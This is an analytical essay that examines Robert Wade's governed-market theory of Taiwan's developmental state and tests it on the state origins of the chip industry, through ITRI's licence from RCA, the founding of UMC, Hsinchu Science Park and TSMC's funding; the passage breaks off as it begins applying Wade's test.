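# Taiwan's Developmental State and the State Origins of TSMC

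## Wade's theory of the governed market

Scholars use the term "developmental state" for the government institutions that steered Taiwan's industrialisation after 1949. People most often cite Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which began in 1987 and makes chips that other firms design, as the product of that state. Scholars disagree about how much the state did. *Governing the Market* (1990), by Robert Wade, a political economist who had earlier worked at the World Bank, makes the fullest case that it did a great deal.

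In 1962 Taiwan's income per head was about $170, eighty-fifth in the world and level with Zaire. By 1986 it was about $3,580, thirty-eighth in the world and next to Greece. Output grew by 8.8 percent a year between 1953 and 1986. Raw and processed farm goods made up 85 percent of exports in 1955, but by 1985 industrial products made up 90 percent. Incomes also stayed more equal than in Japan, Korea or the United States.

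The Kuomintang, or Nationalists, who retreated to Taiwan after losing the Chinese civil war, ran a one-party state until the late 1980s, censored the press and jailed dissidents. About two million mainlanders arrived between 1945 and 1949, increasing the island's population by nearly a third. The party's officials were mostly mainlanders, while most businesspeople were native Taiwanese, and the two groups didn't much trust each other. The state owned the banks and many of the large plants that supplied basic materials. There were also many small private companies. Firms with fewer than a hundred employees made up 96 percent of all firms but produced only about a quarter of manufacturing output.

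A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon with tiny circuits that store data or carry out instructions. Factories called fabs make chips in batches on thin silicon discs called wafers. Design and manufacture can be separate businesses. A fabless firm designs chips and pays others to make them, while a pure-play foundry makes only other firms' designs. A few good engineers can start a design firm, but a fab takes a great deal of capital. Korea's four chip-making conglomerates committed more than $1.2 billion to semiconductors between 1983 and 1986. One would expect an economy of small firms to produce designers more readily than fabs. Taiwan developed both after a public institute bought chip technology from the American company RCA, so the industry is a good case for examining the state's role.

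### Three explanations of the same growth

Wade (2018), in *The Developmental State*, recalls that before the 1980s the standard Western advice to poor countries gave the state a leading part in development. During the 1980s the advice changed to deregulation and open borders, just as it became clear that a few East Asian economies were catching up with the West. Supporters of each approach wanted to use these economies as evidence in the argument that Wade joined.

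According to the free market theory, Taiwan and its neighbours grew because their governments interfered very little. Milton and Rose Friedman contrasted these countries, "relying extensively on private markets", with stagnant, centrally planned India and China. If the theory is right, domestic prices in the fast-growing countries should be close to world prices, and growth should pick up once governments withdraw.

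Other economists saw extensive intervention but thought its effects cancelled out. Under this simulated free market theory, a government that protects its home market also subsidises exports, so that overall, manufacturers gain about as much from selling abroad as from selling at home. The trade economist Jagdish Bhagwati argued that most of the successful East Asian economies had come close to this. The theory implies that a government could remove both the protection and the subsidies without changing much of what the economy produced.

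According to Wade's governed market theory, governments deliberately got some prices "wrong" and also used pressures other than prices, so firms invested more, and in different things, than they would have under either of the other regimes. This view reflects a disagreement about what causes growth. The two market theories attribute growth mainly to the efficient use of resources, while Wade attributes it mainly to the accumulation of capital, because new machinery brings new techniques into use.

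### From Johnson's model to a causal theory

Wade built on the political scientist Chalmers Johnson's model of the "capitalist developmental state", which Johnson had drawn from Japan and its neighbours. In this model, the state puts economic growth ahead of welfare and accepts private property and markets. An elite bureaucracy under a "pilot agency" guides private firms and consults them constantly. Bureaucrats "rule" while politicians "reign", and the politicians' job is to shield the officials and keep the groups the system depends on for support from turning against it.

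On page 26 Wade objects that Johnson's account is "not, however, much of a theory". It describes institutions without making clear what it contrasts them with, and says little about which policies they produced or how those policies affected industry. Most of the arrangements Johnson lists are also compatible with a government that only simulates a free market. The account also fits Taiwan only partly. Taiwan had the insulated bureaucracy, but private business had little formal say in policy, and officials dealt more with public enterprises and laboratories than with industry associations.

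Wade's alternative theory has three layers of causes. The most direct are very high productive investment, more investment in certain key industries than would have occurred without the government, and the exposure of many industries to foreign competition, abroad if not at home. The second includes a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and much of the later difficulty comes from that claim.

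One layer back are the policies. Wade names seven means of guidance:

1. redistributing farmland;
2. controlling the financial system and subordinating it to industry;
3. keeping exchange rates, interest rates and prices stable;
4. limiting foreign competition at home and rationing foreign exchange;
5. promoting exports;
6. acquiring technology from multinationals and building a national research system;
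7. assisting particular industries.

Taiwan's policies worked together to steer private money into industry. Land reform stopped rich families from accumulating estates, and financial controls limited fortunes from money-lending, which left industry as the obvious place to invest. Cheap food held down wages, and protection and tax breaks raised profits in chosen sectors. Wade (2003), in a new introduction to *Governing the Market*, describes this as the creation of "rents" (returns above the normal market level) to draw investment into activities the government thought important. The state then had to discipline the firms that received these rents, because otherwise the firms would have pocketed the money and stayed inefficient.

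The last layer of the theory is political. Taiwan and Korea were authoritarian and "corporatist", meaning the state licensed a few interest groups, gave each a monopoly of representation and monitored them in return. Officials could therefore favour long-term investment without much fear of lobbies or voters.

### Leading, following and making a difference

Wade gives most attention to the seventh means, which is part of what he calls industrial policy. He uses the term for government action meant to change what an economy's firms produce and invest in. The existence of such a policy proves very little about its effect, because a government that depends on prosperity for its legitimacy has reason to attach its name to projects likely to succeed anyway. It can ask firms which projects they consider most promising, add a small subsidy and share the credit.

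Wade draws two distinctions on page 28 to separate this from real steering. A government leads the market when it takes the initiative on a product or technology and puts public money or influence behind it. It follows the market when it adopts a proposal from firms. Either action is "big" if it makes a real difference to investment and "small" if it does not.

| | Big: changes investment | Small: changes little or nothing |
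|---|---|---|
| **Leading** | Korea's steel company POSCO, which the state set up after first trying to get private producers to take on the project | Taiwan's 1984 fund of $5 million a year for joint projects between private firms and public laboratories |
| **Following** | Samsung's four-megabit memory chip of the late 1980s, financed with almost interest-free loans from a banking system under government control | Japan's industry ministry as Bhagwati describes it, reassuring firms such as Mitsubishi about decisions they had made themselves |

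Wade himself classifies POSCO as leadership and Bhagwati's version of the Japanese ministry as followership. The other two classifications apply his definitions to cases he describes.

Minutes, plans and interviews can usually establish who proposed a project, which determines its row. Its column depends on what would have happened without the state's involvement, and no archive records whether Samsung would have built the same chip, at about the same time, with ordinary loans. If it would have, the case moves one cell to the right, to small followership, and no longer supports Wade's theory, because small followership is consistent with both market theories. Only the big cells imply an economy different from the one free or neutral markets would have produced.

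An intervention can change outcomes without improving them, and Wade says explicitly that whether it helped "has to be established independently". He gives Taiwan's car industry as an example of intervention that did not help. The government protected the industry for decades, and he agrees with the island's economists that the results were as bad as textbooks predict, though he thinks the case unusual. Even an industry that becomes competitive may have used more resources than it was worth. Money and engineers that went into electronics were not available to textiles, which were already profitable, so one sector's success does not show that the country as a whole benefited.

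### Evidence without a counterfactual

"What would have happened in the absence of the intervention is always unknown", Wade writes on page 30. Comparing heavily assisted industries with lightly assisted ones does not get round this. If the assisted ones grow more slowly, the help may have failed, or the government may have picked industries that needed years of help before they could grow. He therefore proposes five kinds of indirect evidence:

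1. How far the conditions that market theories favour were present, including free trade, competitive labour markets and interest rates that reflected the scarcity of capital.
2. The histories of particular industries, to see who took the initiative and whether firms would have acted at about the same time unaided.
3. The government's instruments, such as import controls, credit and public enterprises, and whether they were strong enough to move investment.
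4. Central agencies with the power to coordinate those instruments and with goals for the structure of industry.
5. Political power that was fairly unified, in the hands of people committed to industrialisation.

The last three show that a government could have steered industry, but not that it did or that steering helped. The argument therefore depends mostly on the industry histories, which can't show what would have happened without steering.

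Wade reports a good deal of evidence from Taiwan that fits his opponents' view. Exporters could import their materials nearly free of duty, unions had little effect on wages, and an unregulated market handled roughly 30 percent of lending in the 1970s. In 1969, the one year with detailed figures, average incentives to export and to sell at home were about equal.

However, the averages hid large differences between industries. Manufacturers competing with imports had strong incentives to sell at home, while the established export industries had incentives to sell abroad. Officials kept about 41 percent of import categories under control until 1970, a decade after the reforms that supposedly opened the economy. Wade's best evidence may be the timing of investment in machinery and chemicals. A market would normally shift towards these industries as surplus labour ran out and wages rose. Taiwan's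 surplus labour ran out between 1968 and 1970, but the heavy investment came earlier, much of it through public enterprises. This is good evidence that the state acted ahead of price signals, though it does not show whether waiting would have been cheaper.

Wade concludes that the government exercised big leadership "in some industries some of the time". He bases his claim that this helped on what he calls a balance of presumption. Taiwan, Korea and Japan had perhaps the best development records anywhere, and he finds it more plausible that policies designed to speed growth did so than that all three would have grown even faster with less intervention.

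This argument is reasonable, but Wade's own account of Taiwan's starting point weakens it. One ranking of seventy-four developing countries around 1960 placed Taiwan forty-fourth in income but twelfth in social and political development. Wade uses this gap to argue that liberalisation deserves less credit, because a country so well prepared would have responded strongly to any opening. The same reasoning must also take some credit away from industrial policy, even if, as he says, earlier governments had helped create the gap.

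### Objections and replies

In *Industrial Policy*, a talk published by the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, Wade (2014) quotes the economist Gary Becker's view that "the best industrial policy is none at all". The more specific objections, mostly as Wade reports them, concern prices, the choice of cases and dictatorship.

The World Bank calculated in 1983 that developing countries with low price distortions had grown by about 7 percent a year in the 1970s, against 3 percent for those with high distortions. Taiwan scored as a low-distortion country on the same kind of index. Wade answers that the exchange rate dominated the index but had no significant relation to export growth, which it ought to affect. A later World Bank study, *The East Asian Miracle* (1993), found that East Asian prices were closer to world prices than those of other developing regions. Wade replies that the regional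 average included Hong Kong and Singapore, two free-trading cities, and that the report's own data for 1976 to 1985 put Japan, Korea and Taiwan further from world prices than India or Brazil. So one measure makes Taiwan's prices look undistorted, while another makes them look more distorted than India's over an overlapping period. The two measures are built differently, but neither seems reliable enough to base a theory on.

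The same World Bank study concluded that support for specific industries had generally failed, partly on the grounds that productivity grew no faster in the promoted sectors. Wade thinks this test depends too much on the period it covers. Productivity in Korea's car and steel industries grew very slowly in the early years of promotion and then rose sharply, so a study that ended early would have found that promotion had failed.

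Wade's choice of cases is a harder problem for his theory. He mocks the World Bank for basing a general rule about trade on a category that held only Korea, Hong Kong and Singapore, in which Korea far outweighed the others. His own theory rests mainly on Taiwan, Korea and Japan. Many governments tried similar tools with poor results, and Hong Kong grew as fast without them. Wade sets Hong Kong aside as a city-state. He attributes success to how states used the tools rather than to the tools themselves. The successful states, he says, coordinated them patiently, held firms to international standards and were strong enough to refuse private demands. He traces that strength to American aid, a hostile neighbour and wars that had broken up older centres of power. This answers the objection but makes the theory less useful to other governments, few of which could acquire such a history or would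 want to.

Wade does point to successes elsewhere, notably the car industries of Brazil, Mexico and Argentina, and regards the record in Southeast Asia as unsettled. He concedes that the idea needs better measures and a larger sample of countries. But he also describes Taiwanese officials quietly "nudging" foreign companies to buy from local suppliers, sometimes by slowing down their import permits. This kind of policy would be very hard to measure. He expects that the nudges worked and that the usual statistics would miss them. He may be right, but sceptics have no way to check an effect that the statistics miss.

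Wade largely accepts the charge that the governed market depended on authoritarian rule. In his 1990 book, he advises poor countries to build effective political authority before they democratise, though he admits the argument makes him uncomfortable. He cites a study of ninety-eight developing countries in which political competition was associated with slower growth in the 1960s. But he notes that results vary more among authoritarian governments than democratic ones, and that Salazar's Portugal and Perón's Argentina had corporatist institutions and dismal records. In his account, dictatorship gave officials room to act, and how they used it depended on their goals.

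Taiwan's transition to democracy then partly tested the theory. After the Kuomintang lost the presidency in 2000, Wade found that the state still promoted biotechnology through public institutes and cheap loans. It could no longer direct the strategy from above. This supports the view that industrial policy can continue under democracy, but it doesn't show whether the policy could have begun in one.

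After the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998, critics also argued that close ties between states and firms lead to bad loans. Wade grants that these ties encouraged reckless investment, but he puts more blame on governments that had let in short-term foreign money without restraint. Taiwan had kept its controls on such money and was only mildly affected. In the mid-1990s, its short-term foreign debt equalled about 20 percent of its currency reserves, compared with well over 150 percent in Korea.

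In his later work, Wade expects less of the state. *Rethinking industrial policy for low income countries* (Wade, 2009) argues that poorer governments can pursue industrial policy "big" or "small", by leading or by following, according to their means. In 1990 "small" had meant making no real difference; here it seems to describe the scale of the effort. A chapter in UNCTAD's *Rethinking Development Strategies after the Financial Crisis* goes further and argues that the classic developmental state is now viable only for a very few countries with large domestic markets, though a variant may still work for others. Taiwan would not have met this condition, because its manufacturers had run out of customers at home by the late 1950s.

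## How ITRI acquired chip technology and created UMC

Taiwan's chip industry, a test case for Wade's theory, began when the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a public institute, licensed a complete manufacturing process from RCA in 1976. ITRI sent engineers to America to learn the process and built a small factory to try it out. In 1980 some of those engineers moved to a new company, United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), which became Taiwan's first chip manufacturer.

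This way of acquiring technology has five steps:

1. choose a technology that local industry could use but doesn't have;
2. license it from a foreign company;
3. train engineers in that company's own plants;
4. build a pilot plant at home and show that it can make saleable goods at a reasonable cost;
5. move people and know-how, and sometimes equipment, into a new company, called a spin-off.

The project involved little research in the usual sense, because the knowledge already existed in American factories. The difficulty was making it work in Taiwan. Robert Tsao, who worked on the project and later ran UMC, called it "a technology transfer project, rather than a research and development project" in an interview for the Computer History Museum's *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* (2011). The government chose the product, paid for the learning and would have borne the loss if the pilot plant had failed.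 This differed from subsidising an existing firm, which would already have had a business and decided how to run it.

### Sun, Pan and the overseas engineers

Sun Yun-suan, the economics minister, founded ITRI in 1973 by merging three government research centres for chemicals, metals and mining. The institute started with 400 employees and added an electronics centre in 1974, according to *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute* by the US National Academies. That centre, later renamed the Electronics Research and Service Organization (ERSO), ran the chip project.

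The historian Ling-Ming Huang recounts in *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* that Chiang Ching-kuo, who then led the government, wanted a "technical breakthrough" for industry. The head of telecommunications, Fang Hsien-chi, discussed the problem with Pan Wen-yuan, a Chinese American engineer from RCA. Pan toured Taiwan's factories, and the two men proposed to Sun that Taiwan import chip manufacturing. The government committed to the plan in 1974, after a breakfast meeting Sun hosted in a Taipei noodle restaurant.

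Pan then assembled a technical advisory committee of ethnic Chinese engineers working in the United States. They advised the government to focus on specific products instead of scientific research, and picked electronic watches. Taiwan already had plants that packaged chips (sealed them in cases with connecting leads), but they relied on foreign investors and imported components. The committee wanted ITRI to learn every stage of chip manufacturing and sell its chips on the world market.

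Some Taiwanese officials and overseas engineers disagreed and thought the government should create good conditions for innovation but stay out of making and selling chips. Nobody tried their alternative, so the project's success does not prove them wrong. Expert advice of this kind did not always turn out well. In 1982 the government made biotechnology a priority on the recommendation of a later advisory group, and thirty years on the National Academies doubted that the modest results were worth the money.

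### A low-power chip and a dated process

The committee chose CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) chips. CMOS circuits combine two kinds of transistor, the tiny switches that make up a chip, so that current flows mainly when the circuit changes state. They use very little power, which matters in a watch that must run for months on a small battery. NMOS, the mainstream technology at the time, was faster but used much more power. The advisers also expected CMOS to allow much smaller circuits later, as Chang and Hsu (1998) explain in *The Development Strategies for Taiwan's Semiconductor Industry*.

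RCA's process was old. The smallest features it could make were about 7 microns, or seven thousandths of a millimetre, across. American companies had already reached 3 microns, but only the older generation was available for licensing. Chang and Hsu argue that this suited a beginner. RCA had complete documentation, plenty of technicians who knew the process and reliable equipment. Products made with it were already on the market, so the Taiwanese could also learn how to design for customers and sell to them.

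*Technology Transfer in Taiwan's Semiconductor Industry, 1974-1983* (Wang, 2003) reports that by the time ITRI had absorbed the licensed process and passed it to UMC, the leading American and Japanese companies had reached 1.5 microns. A single licence could not have been enough to keep up. Between 1979 and 1983, the government spent another NT$670 million on a project at ITRI that included moving from 7 microns to 3.

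### The RCA contract

ITRI and RCA signed the "CMOS IC Technology Transfer Licensing Agreement" on 5 March 1976, according to Taiwan Today's *Veteran tells story of Taiwan's semiconductor industry* (2010). The article profiles Chintay Shih, who joined ITRI a few days before the signing and later became its president. Chang and Hsu give 1975, but 1976 is the safer date because it also fits the departure of the first trainees that April.

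The government had budgeted $10 million over four years for the whole project. Jackson Hu, a former chairman of UMC, wrote in a DIGITIMES opinion piece that RCA's licence fee was $3.5 million. If the fee came out of that budget, $6.5 million was left for everything else, including the plant and the training.

RCA seems to have faced competition for the deal despite Pan's connection with the company. Tsao and Hu both recall that fourteen companies were in the running, and Hu says RCA offered the best terms. Chun-yen Chang, a professor who says he sat on the five-member selection committee, remembers only two bidders, RCA and Hughes. In his interview for the Computer History Museum, he says that both were eager to sell and that RCA's technology was more mature.

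RCA had to teach the Taiwanese how to run every part of a chip business. ITRI sent nineteen engineers in April 1976 and more than thirty in all, who trained at four RCA sites. They studied chip design, wafer processing, testing, packaging and equipment. Tsao learned production planning and logistics and brought back a full set of RCA's management rules, which UMC later adopted. Shih, who led the process team, saw his job as turning RCA's methods into standard procedures that would work in Taiwan.

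The engineers already knew a good deal about semiconductors. Chun-yen Chang had helped set up a semiconductor laboratory at National Chiao Tung University in 1964 with United Nations funding. He and his colleagues built much of the equipment by hand and made their first silicon transistor in May 1965. Chang says almost all the trainees had passed through this laboratory. That is probably an overstatement, since Shih came straight from a doctorate at Princeton and a job in San Diego, and Huang finds that many of the others had also studied abroad. But the laboratory did give ITRI a supply of people who already understood silicon. Chang had taught himself quantum mechanics from books and journals because Chiang Kai-shek's government, which had killed his father in 1950, would not let him leave the island.

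Shih recalls that a group of Brazilian engineers was training at RCA's plant in Findlay, Ohio, under an arrangement similar to Taiwan's. He says Brazil's project failed because the country lacked the right conditions, and he credits Taiwan's success to sound policy, a good supply of talent and a helpful business environment. This is one participant's explanation of a rival's failure, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that buying a licence and sending trainees was not enough by itself.

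The project also ran into trouble with Taiwan's own government. RCA would guarantee results only if ITRI bought the same equipment that RCA used, but Taiwanese law required open bidding for large public purchases. Tsao asked the National Audit Office for an exemption every week and did not get one. He finally bought the machines through the New York office of a state trading agency, using a loophole that he admits was illegal, and was then investigated for almost a year. Military officials held up a design tape on its way abroad because they could not read it. They let it through after assigning an inspector, who, Tsao says, understood nothing. Coordination here seems to have come largely from the project's staff, who worked around officials, rather than from central agencies, as in Wade's theory.

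### Yield at the pilot plant

ITRI's plant began its pilot run at the end of 1977, making chips for watches and musical greeting cards. The plant's reputation rests largely on its yield, the share of chips that work when tested. A plant pays to process the whole wafer, including the chips that fail, so a higher yield lowers the cost of each working chip.

RCA guaranteed a yield of 17 percent, meaning that 17 of every hundred chips would work. Chun-yen Chang says the plant achieved more than 70 percent, and Tsao did not dispute an interviewer's figure of 70 to 80 percent. If processing a hundred chips costs the same at either yield, each working chip costs less than a quarter as much at 70 percent as at 17 percent.

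These numbers come from project participants speaking more than thirty years later. The comparison also overstates the achievement, because a seller guarantees only what it is sure a novice can reach. Tsao acknowledges this, attributing the result to new equipment and a low initial target as well as to good engineers. Chang and Shih go further, claiming that the plant outperformed RCA's own factories, but neither gives RCA's yield. Chang recalls the plant surprising RCA soon after it opened, while Shih says it overtook RCA "in a few years". Yield also varies by product, since a smaller chip is less likely to contain a defect. The pilot plant clearly worked, but it is uncertain how far it outperformed RCA's factories.

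### From pilot plant to company

RCA and Hughes were willing sellers, so a private firm could in principle have bought the same technology. But most of Taiwan's private electronics companies were assemblers, and Wang considers them too small to import it. Planners in the 1970s expected it to take more than ten years before any existing industry could lead the way into high technology. Companies were also held back by staff turnover, because a firm that pays to train engineers loses its investment when they leave for a competitor. Part of ITRI's purpose was to have its staff move into industry, and by 2008 about 13,000 had done so.

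At least one private company, Fine Products Microelectronics, had relevant skills. Founded in 1970, it made transistors for radios with methods from Chun-yen Chang's laboratory and lasted seventeen years. ITRI hired two of its best engineers, F. C. Tseng and E. D. Liu, for the RCA project, and they later rose to the top of TSMC and UMC. Fine Products might have gone further if it had kept them, so its modest record does not clearly show that private firms would have failed to build a chip industry unaided. If they would have failed, the RCA project was a case of what Wade calls big leadership.

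ITRI's managers had always meant to hand the technology to industry, and in 1980 they created UMC to receive it. UMC was incorporated on 22 May 1980, according to its *FAQs*, which should be the most reliable source for the date. Taiwan Today puts the spin-off in 1981, and Chang and Hsu at one point date the company to 1979, the year it applied for a site in the new science park at Hsinchu.

UMC's backers included the government, private investors and ITRI's venture capital subsidiary. Tsao says the company also gave the government 15 percent of its shares as payment for the technology. Only part of the pilot plant's team moved to UMC. ITRI kept the plant and continued to sell chips from it, competing with the company it had created. Tsao resented this, and he insists that UMC received no subsidies. That may be right in a narrow sense, but UMC was also the obvious customer for the improvements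 that ITRI was still developing at public expense.

UMC started production in April 1982. It designed, made and packaged its own chips, and became a pure-play foundry only in 1995. ITRI's engineers feared that UMC's factory was too big for the few products they could supply, at first chips for watches and music cards. Tsao compares a fab to a hotel, because most of the costs of both are fixed. A hotel that breaks even at 60 percent occupancy keeps most of the revenue from each additional guest, but loses heavily if it falls short.

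A boom in telephone exports kept UMC's factory busy. Taiwan's telephone exports jumped from 4 million to 24 million in 1983, and UMC happened to make a chip for the dialler when American and Japanese suppliers could not keep up with demand. Chang and Hsu report that UMC had broken even by November 1982, and Tsao says revenue passed one billion Taiwan dollars the following year. The boom ended that September, and the factory stood almost idle for about half a year. No government planner had foreseen the boom, but the government had prepared a company that could take advantage of it.

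### Hsinchu Science Park

K. T. Li, a former finance minister, wanted to reproduce Silicon Valley in Taiwan. He consulted Frederick Terman, the Stanford engineering dean who had led the creation of the university's research park. Li and his colleagues decided to put technology companies in a park next to good universities and to offer them tax breaks and simpler administration. The park opened on 15 December 1980, according to the website t.media. It adjoined National Tsing Hua University and National Chiao Tung University and was close to ITRI.

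Companies were slow to move into the park. Chun-yen Chang remembers only two at the start, one of them UMC. The park's director, Irving Ho, who had worked at IBM, toured Silicon Valley trying to recruit more and found it very hard. Over the next few years, engineers returning from America began setting up chip design firms in the park. Ding-Yuan Yang, who headed planning and marketing at ITRI, recalled advising some returning friends to spend a few years at the institute before going into industry. Because so many engineers had shared teachers and employers, an engineer might call a former classmate in the middle of the night for help with a technical problem.

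By the end of 2010, the Hsinchu park had 449 companies with combined revenue of more than $40 billion. In 2025 its revenue was NT$1.7 trillion, according to government figures in the Taipei Times (2026). The Southern Taiwan Science Park, which opened in 1996 when Hsinchu was running out of room, has overtaken it, with revenue of NT$2.97 trillion in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Hsinchu's revenue rose 36 percent to NT$1.12 trillion, out of a total of NT$3.54 trillion for Taiwan's three science parks. Newtalk's *AI動能強勁 科學園區上半年營收3.54兆元創同期新高* (2026) reports these half-year figures from the council that oversees the parks, which attributes much of the growth to demand for AI.

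It is much harder to tell how far the park itself made its companies more successful. The National Academies cite an estimate that firms inside are 66 percent more productive than firms outside. The figure seems to rest on data from the park's administration, in which value added averages 50 percent of revenue inside the park and 30 percent in manufacturing outside it, a difference of about two-thirds. But this ratio measures the share of revenue left after a firm pays its suppliers, not output per worker or per machine. It also varies between industries. A chip designer buys few materials, so it would have a higher ratio than a bicycle maker wherever it was located.

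The firms in the park were also not a random sample, because they had applied to enter and the government had set the park up for technology-intensive firms. In 2010, 65 percent of the park's workers had at least a junior college degree, compared with 18 percent in all Taiwanese manufacturing. Firms with such staff would probably have done better than average anywhere in Taiwan. A fairer test would follow the same firms before and after they moved in, or compare admitted firms with similar applicants that were narrowly rejected.

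## Did the state create TSMC?

By the mid-1980s Taiwan had a science park, UMC and a growing number of chip designers, but no factory that could make their most advanced designs in commercial quantities. UMC and Vitelic, a Chinese American design firm, had developed 256-kilobit and one-megabit memory chips. ERSO and its partners feared that the designs would lose their value before anyone in Taiwan built a suitable factory, so they sold the production rights to Hyundai in Korea and to Sony and NMB in Japan. Wade reports in *State-Led Industrialization*, a chapter of his 1990 book, that the sales dismayed senior officials, who then looked harder for a multinational to make such chips in Taiwan.

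Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance* describes ITRI as "responsible for creating" TSMC. The events of 1985 to 1987 support much of that claim, but they give less reason to credit the state with what TSMC later became.

### Morris Chang and the foundry idea

Morris Chang was born in China in 1931 and spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, including six running its semiconductor business. He left in 1983, worked briefly at General Instrument, and became president of ITRI in August 1985 at the Taiwanese government's invitation. A few weeks later K. T. Li, the minister behind the Hsinchu park, asked him to plan a new semiconductor company. In the *Oral History Interview* he recorded in 2007 for SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, Chang recalls that Li gave him about four days to do it.

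Chang proposed a pure-play foundry, a company that would only make chips designed by others. Nearly all chip companies then designed, made and sold their own products, and some rented out spare factory capacity. According to TSMC's *Company Profile*, the company's charter bars it from designing or making chips under its own brand. Customers could therefore hand over their designs without giving them to a competitor.

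Chang reached the idea of a foundry largely by ruling out everything else. Taiwan was weak in research, circuit design and marketing, and it owned almost no patents. Its one possible strength was manufacturing. A foundry needed no designs of its own and only a simple sales operation. It would also face fewer lawsuits, because most intellectual property disputes concerned circuit designs. Chang called it the "least evil" choice. He had also read Carver Mead, an American researcher who argued in the late 1970s that chip design could be separated from manufacturing technology. Mead's argument implied that a foundry company could work, though he had not proposed one.

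The plan's weakness was that it had almost no customers. Established chipmakers would send a foundry only money-losing products and overflow orders, which they would take back once they had built more capacity. Chang hoped that new chip design companies would become customers. At Texas Instruments and General Instrument, he had met many designers who wanted to start companies but could not raise the money for a fab. A foundry would let them start without their own fab. But somebody had to pay for the foundry before those companies appeared, and a private investor had little reason to do so.

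Robert Tsao, who ran UMC, says the foundry model was his idea. He told the Computer History Museum that in 1984 the economics minister asked him to expand UMC, and that he proposed a new company to make chips for many small design firms. Li sent him to New York to consult Chang, who was still at General Instrument. Tsao says someone forwarded him a letter in which Chang then told Li that the plan was unworkable and that only memory chips had a future in Taiwan. His account is uncorroborated, and he has an obvious interest in claiming credit. If it is right, Taiwan's government was already discussing the foundry model before Chang arrived, and TSMC depended less on one man's insight than most histories suggest.

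### Philips and the reluctant investors

Chang presented his plan to the cabinet on 10 September 1985. Its opponents included Chen Li-an, the head of the National Science Council, according to Wu Tsong-min's *台灣電子業的發展與台積電* (2025), a lecture on Taiwan's electronics industry that draws on Chang's memoir. In TVBS News' *Morris Chang on his legacy, TSMC journey and semiconductors*, Chang recounts that the premier, Yu Kuo-hwa, would go ahead only with a foreign partner that knew semiconductors. Chang approached Intel and Texas Instruments, but both declined. Philips, the Dutch electronics company, was the only significant investor willing to join, and it reached an agreement in late 1986.

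Local investors were almost as hard to find. The government asked several of the island's richest families to invest, according to SemiWiki, a website on the chip industry. Wu reports that most private companies were unwilling, though the computer maker Mitac showed interest. Wang Yung-ching, the founder of Formosa Plastics, at first refused and later bought 5 percent for about $7 million. He could have afforded more, since his company put $1.9 billion into a petrochemical plant in Texas in 1990.

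Wang also complained to Chang that Chang should have come to him before going to the government, because together they might already have built the business. This complaint is the closest thing to direct evidence that a private Taiwanese founder was available, but it is weak. Wang had been slow to support Chang's project, and he thought the business was much easier than it was, doubting that contract manufacturing could involve much technology.

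### How much money, and whose

Published accounts disagree about how much money TSMC started with and how much of it came from the state. Chang gave one set of figures in a 2007 public discussion with the head of Nvidia, the Computer History Museum's *An Evening with Morris Chang in conversation with Jen-Hsun Huang*. The design-software company Cadence published another set, from an early talk about TSMC's finances. Nenni's *A Brief History of TSMC* (2012) gives the state a much smaller share than any other account does.

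| Source | Total | State | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | $145 million (NT$5.8 billion) | 48.3% | 27.6% |
| Computer History Museum (Chang) | $220 million | 48% | 27% |
| Cadence | $193 million authorised | 48% | 28% |
| SemiWiki | about $211 million, implied by $58 million for Philips's stake | 48% | 27.5% |
| Wade | $135 million start-up cost | almost half | not given |
| Nenni | not given | 21% | 28% |

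Wu and Chang give figures that cannot describe the same total investment. Wu reports $70 million from the state, $40 million from Philips and $35 million from local investors, a total of $145 million. Chang's 2007 figures are about $106 million from the state and about $59 million from Philips. The two sets cannot be combined, because $58 million from Philips would have bought 40 percent of a $145 million company.

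The exchange rate probably explains most of the gap between the dollar totals. NT$5.8 billion equals $145 million at 40 Taiwan dollars to the US dollar, $193 million at 30 and $220 million at about 26. The Taiwan dollar rose by roughly that much between 1985 and the end of the decade, so all three totals could be the same local sum converted at different dates. Wade's $135 million does not fit and may measure something else, such as the cost of starting production.

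TSMC's investors also seem to have paid in stages. TSMC reports that its paid-in capital was NT$1.3775 billion at its founding in February 1987, a little under a quarter of NT$5.8 billion. Wu says the private shareholders signed their subscriptions that April. A first instalment would explain both facts, though neither source describes one.

Nenni's figure of 21 percent is harder to defend. With Philips at 28 percent, it would leave 51 percent for other private investors. That is about twice what Chang remembers, and it is implausible if most of them had to be persuaded to invest. Nenni may have used a figure from a later year, since shareholdings changed over time. An encyclopedia entry, *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Ltd*, puts Philips at about 35 percent in 1996, and Design & Reuse, an industry website, later puts it at 21.5 percent. The best figure for the state's stake at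 the founding is 48.3 percent, held by the cabinet's Development Fund.

The Fund has since sold most of its stake in TSMC. FinanceAsia reported that in one sale the Fund and Philips together raised $1.3 billion from 3.1 percent of the company, many times what it had cost to start TSMC. TSMC's *2018 Annual Report* puts the Fund's remaining stake at 6.38 percent, or 1.65 billion shares. The Fund held exactly the same number in December 2019, and the *2024 Annual Report* still lists it as a director.

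### The pilot plant

The state's shareholding understates its contribution, because TSMC also leased its first fab from the economics ministry and ITRI. Tsao says ITRI had spent five years and $100 million on this second pilot plant and had trained 500 to 600 people to run it. By his account, TSMC paid only $2 million in rent and got $7 million back from ITRI, labeled as commissioned research, so its first three and a half years cost it nothing.

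Tsao was TSMC's main domestic rival for most of his career, and he thought the government had treated UMC badly by comparison. TSMC's own chronology confirms the lease but not the terms. If his $100 million figure is right, though, adding the plant to Wu's figures raises the state's share of the venture from 48 percent to about 70 percent, or $170 million of $245 million. This is a rough estimate, since a pilot plant may be worth less to a business than it cost to build.

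The technology TSMC got through its lease was somewhat dated. Chang estimates that ITRI was one generation behind the industry's leaders when it licensed RCA's process and two and a half behind by 1987, because a laboratory without a commercial business could not keep up with Intel. The plant opened with processes of 3 and 2.5 microns. By mid-1988 TSMC was working at 1.5 microns and told Wade that it was only nine months behind the leading American firms, a claim Wade links to its access to Philips's technology. TSMC was looking for customers and so had reason to understate the gap, and its wafers still had more defects than the Japanese average. But the improvement within about a year was real, and ITRI had achieved nothing comparable on its own.

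### Applying Wade's test

In Wade's terms, the government led. Li asked for the company, the head of a public institute designed it, and the cabinet's fund bought nearly half of it. This would be true even if Tsao had the idea first, as he claims, because he too was answering a minister's request.

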